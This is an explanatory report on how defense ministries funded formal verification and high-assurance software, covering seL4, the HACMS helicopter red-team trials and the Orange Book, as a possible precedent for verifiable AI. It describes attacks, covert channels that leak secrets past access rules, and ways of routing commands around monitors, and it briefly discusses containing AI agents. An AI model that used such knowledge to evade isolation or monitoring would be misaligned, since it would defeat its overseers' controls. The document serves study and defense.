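# Defense funding of formal methods and high-assurance software as a precedent for verifiable AI

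## What formal methods are and how a state can pay for them

Formal methods are techniques for stating mathematically what a system must do and checking, by proof or exhaustive analysis, that it does so. Engineers use them mostly where a software fault could kill people or let an enemy in. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026), a paper on medical-device software, recounts how developers proved the logic of the software that runs the driverless trains on Line 14 of the Paris Métro before writing it as code. Defense ministries have been among the most persistent customers, paying for some five decades for high-assurance software, which comes with strong evidence, often proof, that it meets its safety or security requirements. In the best-known case, a US program called HACMS, a helicopter rebuilt around a verified operating-system kernel, seL4, withstood hired attackers in flight.

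Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has nothing comparable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes certifying AI statistically, contrasts the lack of verifiable risk thresholds in AI governance with aviation, where a flight-control function must have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per hour of operation. If states once paid for proof in aircraft and weapons, perhaps they could pay for it in AI. Whether the precedent applies depends on exactly what the states bought, and therefore on what a proof about software is.

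### Testing and proof

Take a drone whose autopilot computes an angle for a control surface. Too large an angle would tear the surface off, so a small routine forces every command into a safe range:

```
clamp(x, lo, hi):
    if x < lo then return lo
    if x > hi then return hi
    return x
```

With limits of −30 and +30 degrees, a tester might try the commands −100, 0 and 100. The routine correctly returns −30, 0 and 30. But it takes three 32-bit whole numbers, which makes about 8 × 10²⁸ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 2.5 trillion years. Testers therefore choose which inputs to try, often so that every line runs at least once, as it does with these three tests. Running every line gives only a weak guarantee that the code is correct. *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a National Academies study of how the US Defense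 Department builds and buys software, cites evidence that deployed programs often have defects in code that tests did run, but not in a way that exposed the defect. *Software is infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Amazon's DynamoDB database that survived extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing.

A proof first needs a specification, a precise statement of the required behavior. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems (Extended Version)* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) describes the common form, a "contract" with two parts. The precondition must hold when the routine starts, and the postcondition must hold when it ends. For the clamp, the precondition is lo ≤ hi. The postcondition is that the result lies between lo and hi and that no other value in that range is closer to x. Without the closeness requirement, a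 routine that always returned lo would satisfy the contract, and so would one that answered a command of +100 with −30 and moved the surface all the way in the wrong direction.

The proof has three cases. If x < lo, the result is lo, which is within the range because lo ≤ hi, and is the nearest permitted value because x lies below all of them. If x > hi, the result is hi, by the same reasoning. Otherwise x is already in the range and is returned unchanged. These cases cover every whole number, so the contract is proved, without running the program, for every input that meets the precondition, roughly half of the 8 × 10²⁸ possible inputs. Attempting the proof also exposes a problem the tests missed, because the first case fails without the precondition. If a technician enters the limits in the wrong order, as +30 and −30, the program returns 30 for a command of 0.

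Tony Hoare published rules for this kind of reasoning in 1969, building on work by Robert Floyd. In Hoare's notation, {P} A {Q} means that if P holds before program A runs, then Q holds once A has finished. One of the rules covers programs that run in sequence:

from {P} A {Q} and {Q} B {R}, infer {P} A; B {R}.

The clamp's postcondition can serve as the precondition of the motor driver that runs next, so engineers can prove a large program correct piece by piece.

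A person can check three cases, but the tools used on iFACTS, a British air-traffic control system, had to establish more than 150,000 separate facts, and people make mistakes at that scale. Engineers therefore use a proof checker, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Isabelle/HOL, Rocq (known until 2025 as Coq) and Lean all include one. The National Academies point out that a third party can audit such a proof automatically, without trusting the reasoning of whoever wrote it. This is very useful to a ministry that does not trust its suppliers. A failure to find a proof is harder to interpret. No tool can determine the correctness of every program, so a failed attempt may be due to a bug, or only to a weak tool or a missing annotation. Huang and colleagues describe such failures as the most common experience in daily practice. The engineers adjust the program,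 the specification or the proof, and try again.

Model checking uses a search instead of an argument by cases. The tool builds every state that a simplified version of the program can reach and looks for a path to a forbidden one, such as a state in which the autopilot and the pilot both command the motor. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the simplification reduces each whole-number variable to two values, zero and not zero. For suitable properties, finding no path proves that the original program is free of the fault, but a path that is found may be an artifact of the simplification. Exhaustive analysis is particularly good at finding faults that depend on the order of events. Before NASA launched its Deep Space 1 probe, analysts who applied formal methods to the control software found five timing faults, and the developers said that testing would have missed them.

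### What a proof leaves to trust

Suppose the drone's engineers switch from whole numbers to floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store fractions. This format includes a special value, "not a number", which results from operations such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether it is smaller or larger than another value comes out false. If a faulty sensor calculation produces this value, both comparisons in the clamp come out false and the value goes to the motor unchanged. The earlier proof remains valid for whole numbers but does not cover this case. A proof is about a mathematical model, and someone has to make sure that the model matches the machine. Bernardi and colleagues give a similar example, in which the same one-line definition of the factorial function, applied to 30, gives 458793068007522304 in one programming language and a 33-digit number in another,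 because the two languages store whole numbers differently.

Even a faithful model covers only part of the machine. The trusted computing base is the part of a system that must work correctly for a given security property to hold. If the property is that the control surface never leaves its safe range, this base includes the clamp, the processor, the operating system and any other code that can write to the motor. In practice, engineers must also trust the compiler that translated the clamp into machine instructions. Huang and colleagues traced such dependencies for HACL*, a cryptographic library with proofs of correctness and memory safety. Apart from the library and CompCert, a verified compiler that can translate it, every link in the chain was unverified, including the Linux operating system.

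CompCert also shows how sharp the boundary between verified and unverified code can be. Researchers tested it and several mainstream compilers with randomly generated programs. They found hundreds of bugs in the mainstream compilers and a handful in CompCert, all in its front end, which was unverified at the time. They used about six years of processor time looking for cases where CompCert produced wrong code.

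A proof covers only some parts of a system, so a buyer needs an account of how the evidence fits together. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure. Engineers usually call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026), a paper on checking AI-written code for safety-critical systems, describes it as the usual way to organize the evidence that certification standards require. The drone's case might include the proof of the clamp, bench tests of the motor, and an argument that no other program can reach the motor. How to combine such different kinds of evidence is an open problem, and the National Academies call for theoretical and practical advances on it. Certification comes after the assurance case, when an authority accepts the system on the basis of prescribed evidence.

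### Four ways for a state to pay

Three kinds of organization appear repeatedly in the American part of this history. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) commissions high-risk research from universities and companies. The armed services, such as the Army, the Navy and the Air Force, buy and operate weapons, and their program offices write the requirements. Prime contractors, such as Boeing and Raytheon, sign the main contract for a weapon system and subcontract parts of the work.

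A state can push a technique forward by funding research to develop it, whether or not anyone later buys products that use it. It can also create a pull through requirements or purchases that reward suppliers who deliver a given property or exclude those who do not. The difference matters because research funding can meet its own goals, such as good papers and working tools, without changing the market.

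**Research contracts** are the simplest form of push funding. *Contract Types* (Manuel 2014), a legal overview for the US Congress, divides federal contracts by who bears the risk of rising costs. The contractor bears it under a fixed-price contract, and the government bears it under a cost-reimbursement contract. Research usually calls for cost reimbursement, because no one can price a proof before it is found. *Subpart 16.3* of the federal procurement rules lets an agency pay a researcher's costs plus a fixed fee when it cannot know in advance how much effort the work will take. Contractors can then take on work that would otherwise be too risky for them, but they have very little reason to economize. The state also bears the larger risk that the technique fails, or that it works and no one uses it.

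**Demonstration and transition funding** pays for the next step, which is moving a research result into a fielded military system or a commercial product. Neither the researcher nor the weapon program has normally budgeted for this transition. In HACMS, DARPA paid for the helicopter trial. More recently, the Air Force has been retrofitting its MQ-9 Reaper drone as part of another DARPA demonstration (CSIAC, *DARPA Calls on Industry to Assist With Improving, Strengthening DoD Cybersecurity*). In June 2025, DARPA opened an accelerator program to spread the methods across military suppliers (Supply Chain Connect, *DARPA Rolls Out New Software Systems Accelerator Program*). The National Academies propose going further and placing DARPA-funded "formal methods engineers" inside weapon programs to build the critical components. In all these arrangements, the state pays most of the cost. The host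 program risks some delay, and the prime contractor risks fairly little, since a successful demonstration obliges no one to buy anything.

**Acceptance rules** cost the state little at the outset. The authority refuses to accept a system without certain evidence, and the supplier must find a way to produce it. A US military system cannot go into full operation until an official grants it an authorization to operate. The DO-178 standard for airliner software requires evidence that can be traced through the whole of development. A 2021 executive order applied a lighter rule to companies that sell ready-made software to the government, requiring them to attest that they followed secure development practices. The supplier pays first and bears the risk of rejection, but it will try to recover the cost in its price, and under a cost-reimbursement contract the government reimburses it. The state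 also risks suppliers learning to produce the paperwork without achieving the property it is supposed to demonstrate.

**Purchase at a premium** means that the state pays more for a product that has the property than for one that lacks it. Amazon's cloud customers already buy this way. They can choose more or less assurance at different prices, and Amazon owes penalties if the service falls short. The supplier must invest before the sale, and loses the investment if the technique fails or the buyer changes its mind. The state may pay the higher price and get nothing measurable for it. Defense buyers have rarely tried this. In their chapter on incentives, the National Academies find that the Defense Department's methods reward prime contractors only for timely delivery and performance and give them no meaningful incentive for assurance. They suggest tying part of a supplier's revenue to assurance.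 Part of the difficulty is contractual, because a program office can list a function such as encrypting a message among its requirements, but assurance is not a function. A machine-checked proof of a stated property might ease this by giving both sides something definite to put in the contract.

### The argument from precedent

The case for treating this history as a model for AI has four premises:

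1. Defense money brought the techniques into being, or brought them to maturity.
2. The techniques worked.
3. Demand from the state made suppliers adopt them.
4. The conditions that made this possible also hold for frontier AI.

If all four premises are true, there is good reason to think state demand could pay for verifiability and reliability in frontier AI. But any one of them could be false without the others, and the practical advice depends on which one it is. The first is mainly about push and the third about pull. Someone who accepts the first two premises but rejects the third should expect more research grants to produce excellent tools that few companies use, and should look to rules and purchases instead. The fourth premise combines several conditions, including a buyer whose business matters to the supplier and a property precise enough to write down. The clamp had an exact specification,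 but it is much less clear what the equivalent would be for a model that answers questions on any subject.

The argument will appeal most to people who worry about the order in which AI's abilities arrive. Even if AI systems will soon be able to do serious damage, and no one will stop the work that leads there, it may still be possible to develop the means of containing and checking them first. This strategy is called differential technological development. State demand suits it because a ministry can pay for a property years before ordinary customers would.

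Some of the properties researchers want to prove belong to the conventional software around the AI model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists proofs that an AI agent can operate only within approved systems, that access controls govern what it can read or write, and that limits on moving data out hold. Other researchers focus on the model itself. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes programs to design AI systems guaranteed to meet their specification, or to meet it with a guaranteed probability. One worry about both approaches is that a defense ministry with better evidence of reliability may field AI sooner and in more dangerous roles.

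Timing is the reason to look for a precedent. Formal methods took two decades to get from Hoare's rules to their first industrial use, toward the end of the 1980s, and few people in AI safety expect to have that long. The tools are now developing faster. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The article begins by observing that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in ordinary software.

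## The verified helicopter: seL4 and the HACMS program

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program, which ran from 2012 to 2017, is the best evidence that defense money can turn proofs about software into a vehicle that withstands attack. It is weaker evidence that defense money creates the proofs, because the program depended on seL4, a kernel that Australian researchers had verified in 2009 with civilian funds. How much the helicopter's survival shows depends on what those researchers proved about seL4 and how much of the helicopter's software the proof covered.

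### From specification to machine code

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the processor, so a fault in it can damage every other program. A microkernel keeps only the functions that need such control and leaves device drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary programs. Heiser (2026), one of seL4's creators, writes in *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics* that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2010) describes a kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions.

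Programs on seL4 can access anything outside themselves only through capabilities. A capability is a token that identifies an object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, and grants certain rights over it. Without the relevant capabilities, a drone's camera software cannot stop the radio software, read its memory or send it a message. Whether an intruder in the camera software can reach the rotor therefore depends on which capabilities that software holds and whether the kernel always enforces them correctly.

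To rule out such mistakes, the researchers described the kernel three times in increasing detail. The abstract specification states what each operation does. For example, it allows the scheduler, which decides which thread (a single strand of a running program) runs next, to choose any thread that is ready or leave the processor idle. The executable specification defines how the scheduler chooses, by searching queues in order of priority and rotating among threads of equal priority. The C code implements this method with arrays and pointers.

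They then proved that each description refines the one above it, meaning that it never does anything the higher one forbids. For each pair, they defined a relation R that links a state s of the detailed system to a state σ of the more abstract one. For every possible step of the detailed system, they proved:

if R(σ, s) holds and the detailed system can move from s to s′, then the abstract system can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

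If the two start in matching states, they match after every step. The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract specification, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. Any property in Hoare's notation that holds for the abstract specification therefore holds for the C code too. As a result, no input can make the kernel hang inside a call, follow a null pointer or write past the end of an array. Writing past the end of an array is a classic way for attackers to inject their own code.

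The proof makes no assumptions about the programs running on the kernel. In the model, a user program may change any memory it can access in any way, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones.

Checking the C code against the executable specification exposed 160 bugs, only 16 of which had been found by testing, early use and automatic code analysis. Most were simple mistakes, such as typos, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools. The verified kernel was only about 10% slower than a comparable unverified one at passing a standard message between programs, taking 227 processor cycles rather than 206.

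The first proof covered the kernel only down to its C code and relied on the compiler being correct. The team later added tools that examine the compiler's output and prove that the machine code behaves as the first proof assumed. On processors where this works, the compiler is no longer part of the trusted computing base. The tools are automatic and offer somewhat less assurance than Isabelle/HOL, the proof checker used for the rest of the verification.

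### Integrity, authority confinement and confidentiality

A kernel can match its specification and still be insecure if the specification is bad. The team therefore proved that the specification can enforce an access policy, which lists a system's components and what each may do to the others. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018) explain the main properties in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the seL4 developers' account of the helicopter.

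Suppose the policy for a drone lets the camera software send messages to the radio software and do nothing else to it. Authority confinement means that the camera software will never gain any right beyond this one. Integrity means that it can never change data that the policy does not let it change. It can alter only its own memory, the radio software's message buffer and the record of whether the radio software is waiting for a message. Confidentiality, which requires a stricter configuration than integrity, means that no component can learn anything about another without permission.

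The confidentiality proof covers hidden channels through data stored in the kernel, but it has a known gap for timing channels because the mathematical model of the processor leaves out time. A program can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes, which can depend, for example, on whether another program has just used the same fast memory.

### The limits of the proofs

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what else a user has to trust, including about 1,200 lines of start-up code and, on Arm processors, about 340 lines of assembly code. The hardware must also behave as modeled, and no device except the processor and its memory-management unit may access memory directly. In practice many devices can, and a hostile driver could direct one of them to overwrite the kernel. Hardware called an IOMMU can confine such a device, but according to the seL4 Foundation's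 *Verified Configurations*, no current proof takes it into account. This matters for any drone that runs its camera driver in untrusted software. Heiser adds that the proofs apply only to a kernel running on a single processor core.

Setting up the system is another weak point. When the machine starts, one program holds all the free memory and hands out capabilities according to a written description. A system the size of a drone's mission computer has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one error could give the camera software a right it should not have. By 2018, Klein, Andronick and their colleagues had proved a precise model of this program correct, but not its code. The seL4 Foundation now lists initialization as proved for some configurations, but the proofs still do not cover the kernel's own start-up code.

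The kernel's record since 2009 fits this picture. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional-correctness defect in verified code in more than 15 years, and small defects in every class of unverified code. More serious ones have since been found. The foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a critical bug, present in every earlier version, that the developers fixed in July 2026. On some 32-bit Arm systems, a program could crash the kernel by asking it to perform cache maintenance on memory that was no longer in use. Verified configurations had this bug too, because the proof assumes that cache operations are correct. Systems built with CAmkES, the component framework used in HACMS, do not give their components the capabilities needed to trigger it. For the next release, the developers audited more of the code outside the proofs and thanked Anthropic for reporting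 some of the faults they fixed.

### Who paid for the first proof

The researchers who verified seL4 worked at NICTA, an Australian research center funded by the country's communications department and the Australian Research Council. They completed the proof on July 29, 2009 (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 News*), three years before HACMS began in August 2012. The program's three managers, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), write in *The HACMS program* that seL4 and the verified compiler CompCert were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund it. Xavier Leroy had built CompCert at INRIA, a French public research institute.

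Defense money did not create the technique behind these two results, but it did help seL4 mature. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, the project page of the group behind the kernel, lists the DARPA project's work: proving control of information flow, removing the need to trust the compiler, bounding the kernel's response times, and supporting Arm's hardware for virtual machines. The helicopter needed virtual machines, and civilian research funders had not been funding helicopter projects. A defense ministry that wanted to repeat this success would need to start with something comparable to seL4, which someone else may have to fund.

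### How DARPA organized HACMS

HACMS aimed to build vehicles whose software was functionally correct and met suitable safety and security requirements. DARPA assumed an attacker who had no physical access to the vehicle but knew everything about it, including the source code. It concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker could use them against many vehicles at once. It also assumed the hardware was correct.

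An Air Team worked on aircraft, and a Ground Team worked on an Army robot and a heavy transport truck. The Air Team's project cost $18 million over four and a half years. Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, and the University of Minnesota developed tools for analyzing the design. Galois, a high-assurance software company, wrote new flight code. The NICTA group supplied the operating system, and Boeing supplied the helicopter.

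Each team had an open research vehicle and a restricted one. The Air Team had a hobby quadcopter, which every researcher could take apart, and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. Researchers tried their tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers, some of them from its defense business, then applied the tools to the helicopter with some help from the researchers. The same DARPA program thus paid for the research and for putting it into practice. The arrangement also tested whether the tools worked for people other than their inventors, which research software often fails to do.

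### Rebuilding the mission computer

Little Bird has two computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and flies the aircraft. The mission computer communicates with the ground and runs the camera. Before HACMS, the mission computer ran 87,000 lines of C++ as a single application on Linux, so an intruder who got in through the camera software was already in the same program as the code that sent commands to the flight computer.

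The engineers compared their method to reinforcing an old building against earthquakes. They first put the whole mission system, including Linux, in a virtual machine (a simulated computer in which old software runs as before) on top of seL4. This step added no security, since an intruder could still access everything inside the virtual machine, but it put a verified kernel underneath.

Next the engineers divided the system among several virtual machines, following the software's existing structure where they could. In the simplified version that Klein, Andronick and their colleagues describe, one machine handled communication with the ground, another handled the camera, and a separate component gave both access to the network. The engineers kept the channels between these parts as narrow as possible. Smaller partitions give stronger isolation but add communication overhead and require more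 rewriting.

They then replaced the virtual machine for ground communication with components that ran directly on seL4. This removed a copy of Linux, and its bugs, from the critical path. They left the camera software in its virtual machine because rewriting it would not have been worth the effort.

Finally, they analyzed the whole system. The quadcopter, which they designed to resemble the helicopter, illustrates the argument. A radio component passes incoming commands to a cryptography component, which checks each one. Only the cryptography component has the keys and a channel to the flight computer. The camera's virtual machine can send messages to the cryptography component but cannot read its memory. If the kernel enforces these boundaries and the cryptography component works correctly, the keys cannot leak and only authenticated commands reach the flight computer. An attacker who took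 over the network software could at most inject or alter encrypted packets, which the cryptography component would reject.

Verified isolation is a general way to contain an untrusted component. Nobody had to prove anything about the camera software, which ran on a standard Linux system that the engineers expected to have vulnerabilities. The kernel's theorem holds for any program in the partition, so it would also hold for a neural network. However, the theorem does not cover the content of messages that the policy allows. Attackers who controlled the camera could still send false data to the mission software, which therefore had to check everything it received.

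### Checking the design and generating the code

The argument from isolation holds only if the running system matches the diagram. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) describes the tools meant to ensure this match. The engineers first modeled the aircraft in AADL, a language for describing processors, programs and the connections between them. They then used this same model as input to several other tools.

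AGREE, one of these tools, proves properties of a system from contracts on its components. Each contract pairs an assumption with a guarantee, like the clamp's precondition and postcondition. Suppose the decryption component guarantees to pass on only messages with a valid key, and the router guarantees to send the flight computer only what the decryption component passed on. AGREE can then prove that the flight computer receives only messages with a valid key, without examining either component's code. If the system-level guarantee does not follow from the contracts, the tool produces a scenario in which it fails. Engineers must still establish the lowest-level contracts by other means, such as model checking or testing.

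On Little Bird, the engineers used AGREE to check a NATO protocol that lets several ground stations share control of one aircraft. One station might be allowed only to point the camera, while another can set the route. The engineers verified that, under their design, the helicopter acts on a message only if the station that sent it has the necessary authority.

Resolute builds assurance cases. For example, it divides the claim that the aircraft executes only unmodified commands from the ground station into two smaller claims, that the encryption is sound and that every command passes through the decryption component before execution. It checks the second claim by tracing the paths in the AADL model, and repeats the check whenever the design changes. An ordinary assurance case is a document, which can easily fall out of date as engineers revise the system.

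Galois created a programming language called Ivory for the components themselves. It has no pointer arithmetic, fixes the length of every array and does not let programs request extra memory while running. Ivory code compiles to C that is free of the memory faults attackers usually exploit. Memory safety is much weaker than functional correctness, though. Ivory would still accept a version of the clamp that returned the lower limit when it should have returned the upper one.

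The last tool, Trusted Build, generated the operating system's settings and the code connecting the components directly from the AADL model. Most of the tool was unverified. The team did verify the code that components on seL4 use to communicate, but at first only for one type of connection.

### The attacks

DARPA's red team of professional penetration testers had the source code, design documents and analysis results, and took part in design meetings. They attacked the original vehicles first, then the rebuilt ones at the end of each phase.

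| Stage | Quadcopter | Little Bird | Where the attackers started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 2013 | Original hobby software | Original Boeing software | Outside the vehicle |
| Phase 1 | New flight software in Ivory, authenticated messages | seL4 underneath the existing Linux system | Radio link |
| Phase 2 | Second computer with seL4 and a camera partition | Part of the mission software rewritten in Ivory | Radio link, then inside the camera partition |
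| Phase 3 | Verified operating system on the flight computer, geofence | Part of the flight software rewritten in Ivory, geofence | Also a USB device and the camera software on Little Bird |

The baseline attacks were easy. The quadcopter's radio link had no encryption, so the testers could connect to it in flight, tell it to ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves. They broke into Little Bird, a military aircraft, in less than an hour through configuration and memory problems involving third-party software, and could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked.

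By the end of Phase 1, the researchers had proved that the quadcopter's new software was memory-safe, that it discarded every malformed or unauthenticated message, and that every valid message it received would eventually reach the motor controller. The red team attacked the software for six weeks without breaking in.

In Phase 2, after the red team had again failed to break in remotely, the researchers gave it root access (full administrator rights) to the Linux system in the camera partition, so the testers could run any code they wanted on board. In six weeks they did not get out of the partition or disrupt the operation of either vehicle. During one quadcopter flight they launched an all-out attack from inside the partition, which destroyed the camera application but did not affect the flight-critical functions. The helicopter also flew with the new software, and its safety pilot noticed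 no difference in handling.

In Phase 3 the engineers added a geofence, a small monitor that overrides any behavior that would take the aircraft out of a permitted area. In February 2017, Little Bird took off from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board. Someone had plugged a malicious USB device into the helicopter, as if during maintenance, and a virus on the device tried to spread through the mission software and disable the camera. In another attack, corrupted camera software tried to change the route and send the helicopter into forbidden airspace. Neither attack succeeded, and the pilot never touched the controls.

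In August 2021, DARPA invited visitors at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, to attack the quadcopter. The organizers had disabled its ability to fly for safety. Visitors could do whatever they wanted to the camera software, and their goal was to reach the flight controls from there. None succeeded, according to Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. This result adds little to the red team's, because convention visitors have a few days at most and haven't studied the design for long.

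The red team's failure is impressive, since few real attackers would have the source code, six weeks and administrator rights on board. It is less clear how much the proof contributed, because the engineers also added authentication to a quadcopter that had none, rewrote code in a safer language and divided one large program into partitions. A good team could do all this on an unverified kernel, and the published accounts describe no attack on such a version for comparison. However, as long as its assumptions hold, the proof rules out flaws in the kernel's verified code, which six weeks of failed attacks cannot do.

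### DARPA's claims and the engineers' claims

DARPA describes these results more boldly than the people who built the system do. Its case study *HACMS* reports that the team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines with formal methods, and that the proofs mathematically guaranteed the hackers would stay in the camera partition. It adds that the agency was confident enough to risk the lives of two test pilots, and that the system "has yet to be successfully hacked." But Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins was just as confident in Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), where he said the team had "proofs of correctness" that its systems had no vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit.

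The technical papers, including Cofer's own, claim less. Fisher and her fellow managers also give the figure of 80,000 lines, but they call the code high-assurance, a term that covers very different kinds of evidence. The quadcopter's flight-control functions were written in Ivory, so the guarantee for them was mainly memory safety. Cofer and his coauthors describe the software as provably secure against "many classes" of attack. Klein, Andronick and their colleagues state that the tools did not yet provide an overall proof of the system's security. They had theorems about the kernel and much of its configuration, but they argued informally from these to the security of the aircraft.

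Several parts of the helicopter's software had no proof. The network component was ordinary C code. The flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without formal verification, because its hardware required it. The engineers accepted this because the mission computer shielded the flight computer from outside contact. That was reasonable, but it made the safety of the flight software depend on the mission computer being the only route to the flight computer from outside.

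In its final report, the red team judged the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack", to a degree rare even in hardened systems already in service. It found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the formally verified components it assessed. These findings support the premise that the techniques worked, if "worked" means preventing an intruder in one part of a vehicle from taking over the rest. They do not show that anyone had proved a whole helicopter secure.

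### Harmful commands from an authorized user

The engineers excluded two kinds of attack from the start. Software cannot stop an enemy from jamming a radio frequency, so the aircraft can only detect that it has lost the link and follow a preset plan. They also assumed that an authorized user may give any command, even one that destroys the aircraft, because they thought it would be a mistake to limit in advance what a legitimate operator may do with a military drone. The software therefore checks who sent a command and whether it is well-formed, but not whether it is sensible. The geofence was a partial exception, since it limited where the aircraft could go. Cofer and his coauthors see no straightforward remedy if an attacker takes over an authorized user's identity.

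Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) examine this problem in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*. Their attacker, such as a disgruntled employee, controls the ground station and has also broken into some of the drone's own software. The attacker sends commands that are properly authenticated and well-formed but harmful, such as opening the parachute while the drone is climbing. ArduPilot, a widely used autopilot, has documented rules against this but did not enforce them, and a HACMS-style drone would also obey the command.

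Their remedy is a monitor, called DATUM, that checks each command against additional rules before it reaches the autopilot. An attacker who controlled the drone's network software could route commands around the monitor, so they used seL4 to isolate that software from both the monitor and the autopilot. The monitor detected all three attacks they tried, though only in simulation. With the PX4 autopilot, the average message delay rose from 1.0 to 6.9 milliseconds. Nearly all the increase came from the isolation, and they think a more careful implementation could reduce the delay.

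The difficulty then moves to writing the rules. PX4 lets the ground station set a limit on how fast the drone may pitch, up to 1,800 degrees per second. Earlier researchers had found that a rate of 221 could cause a crash when two other settings, here called P and F, were high. As an example of a rule against this, Amorim and colleagues suggest

n ≤ (m₁ × P) × (m₂ × R) × (m₃ × F),

where n is the new limit, R is a third setting and the m's are adjustable weights. But F is zero by default, which makes the right-hand side zero and forbids every positive limit, including PX4's own default of 220. With positive weights, the rule also becomes more permissive as P and F rise, although the crash happened when they were high. A monitor could enforce this rule without a single error and still fail to protect the drone.

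Even a correct rule limits what the operator can do. Amorim and colleagues point out that a skilled pilot might break the rules and open the parachute to slow the drone and avoid a head-on crash. They let engineers adjust the rules to the operators' skill, so someone still has to decide how far to trust the operators.

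## Defense rules that required proof or safer languages

In HACMS, DARPA paid engineers to rebuild a helicopter's software, whereas rules that a product must meet before the military accepts it leave more of the expense to suppliers, who may decide the business is not worth it. From the 1980s on, American and British defense officials wrote such rules for computers that handled secrets and for equipment whose software failures could kill people. The Pentagon also required most of the software it commissioned to be written in the programming language Ada. The suppliers' response is the most direct evidence on whether government demand makes companies adopt rigorous methods.

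### The Orange Book

By 1970 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but it had no machine it could trust for this. According to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), a history that draws on interviews with participants, teams of testers broke into the existing systems whenever they attacked them. In 1972 an expert panel estimated that the resulting inefficiency cost the Air Force $100 million a year.

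Buyers could see that a product had security features, but not whether a program could get around them. The Defense Department therefore decided to have experts grade commercial products. In 1983 it published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. A center inside the National Security Agency (NSA) evaluated the products that vendors submitted.

The higher grades required the computer to enforce the military's secrecy rules. If L(s) is the clearance of a running program s, and L(o) is the classification of a file o, then

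s may read o only if L(s) ≥ L(o), and
s may write to o only if L(s) ≤ L(o).

The second rule is meant to stop leaks. Suppose an officer with a secret clearance runs a game that a spy has tampered with. The game runs with the officer's clearance, so it can read secret files. Without the second rule, it could copy them into an unclassified file for the spy to collect.

Programs can still get around both rules. The game could fill the disk to signal a 1 and free the space to signal a 0, and an unclassified program could receive the secret one bit at a time by checking the free space. Developers could not close all such "covert channels" without slowing the machine badly, so the Orange Book required them to search for the channels and estimate how fast each could leak data.

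| Class | Main additions | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users control access to their own files | 1 |
| C2 | Auditing, no leftover data in reused storage | 32 |
| B1 | Classification labels and the two rules above | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | A formal specification, checked against the model with a verification tool | 4 |

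Officials expected vendors to start at C2, move to B1, which they nicknamed "training wheels", and then climb to the higher classes as the market grew. But 60 of the 76 evaluations were at C2 or B1. These counts come from Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) and include repeat evaluations of the same product.

### What an A1 proof covered

An A1 proof covered a system's design. The developer had to prove that a formal specification of the security-critical part was consistent with a mathematical model of the policy, but could map the specification to the code informally. Early drafts of the criteria included a further class, A2, which required proofs down to the source code, as the seL4 researchers achieved in 2009. The tools of the early 1980s were too weak for this. On one program of about 4,000 lines, highly trained specialists each verified two to six lines a day.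 At that rate, one specialist would have needed between 7 and 20 years to verify the 10,000-line kernel of SCOMP, a secure communications computer made by Honeywell. Probably fewer than 200 people had the necessary skills.

Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built automated theorem provers, called the resulting standard a "travesty of mathematical proof" because nobody had shown that the running program followed the design. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI thought proving designs was perfectly sensible. He argued that code proofs were irrelevant if the specification was wrong, and that by the time anyone had evaluated a product, the vendor would be three or four versions ahead.

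The policy model also had problems. John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary "System Z" that responds to every request by downgrading all programs and files to the lowest level. He argued that one could prove the model's main security theorem for System Z, although the system protects nothing. Whether this refutes the model is disputed, but the practical problems are clearer. Lipner reports that when the laboratory tried the rules on military email, the system was almost unusable. Developers had to exempt some trusted programs from the rules, which undermined the proof.

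### Why suppliers stopped short of A1

SCOMP earned the first A1 rating, in 1985. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 and never broke even. When the company planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% over B3, so Honeywell gave up the formal work and aimed for B3.

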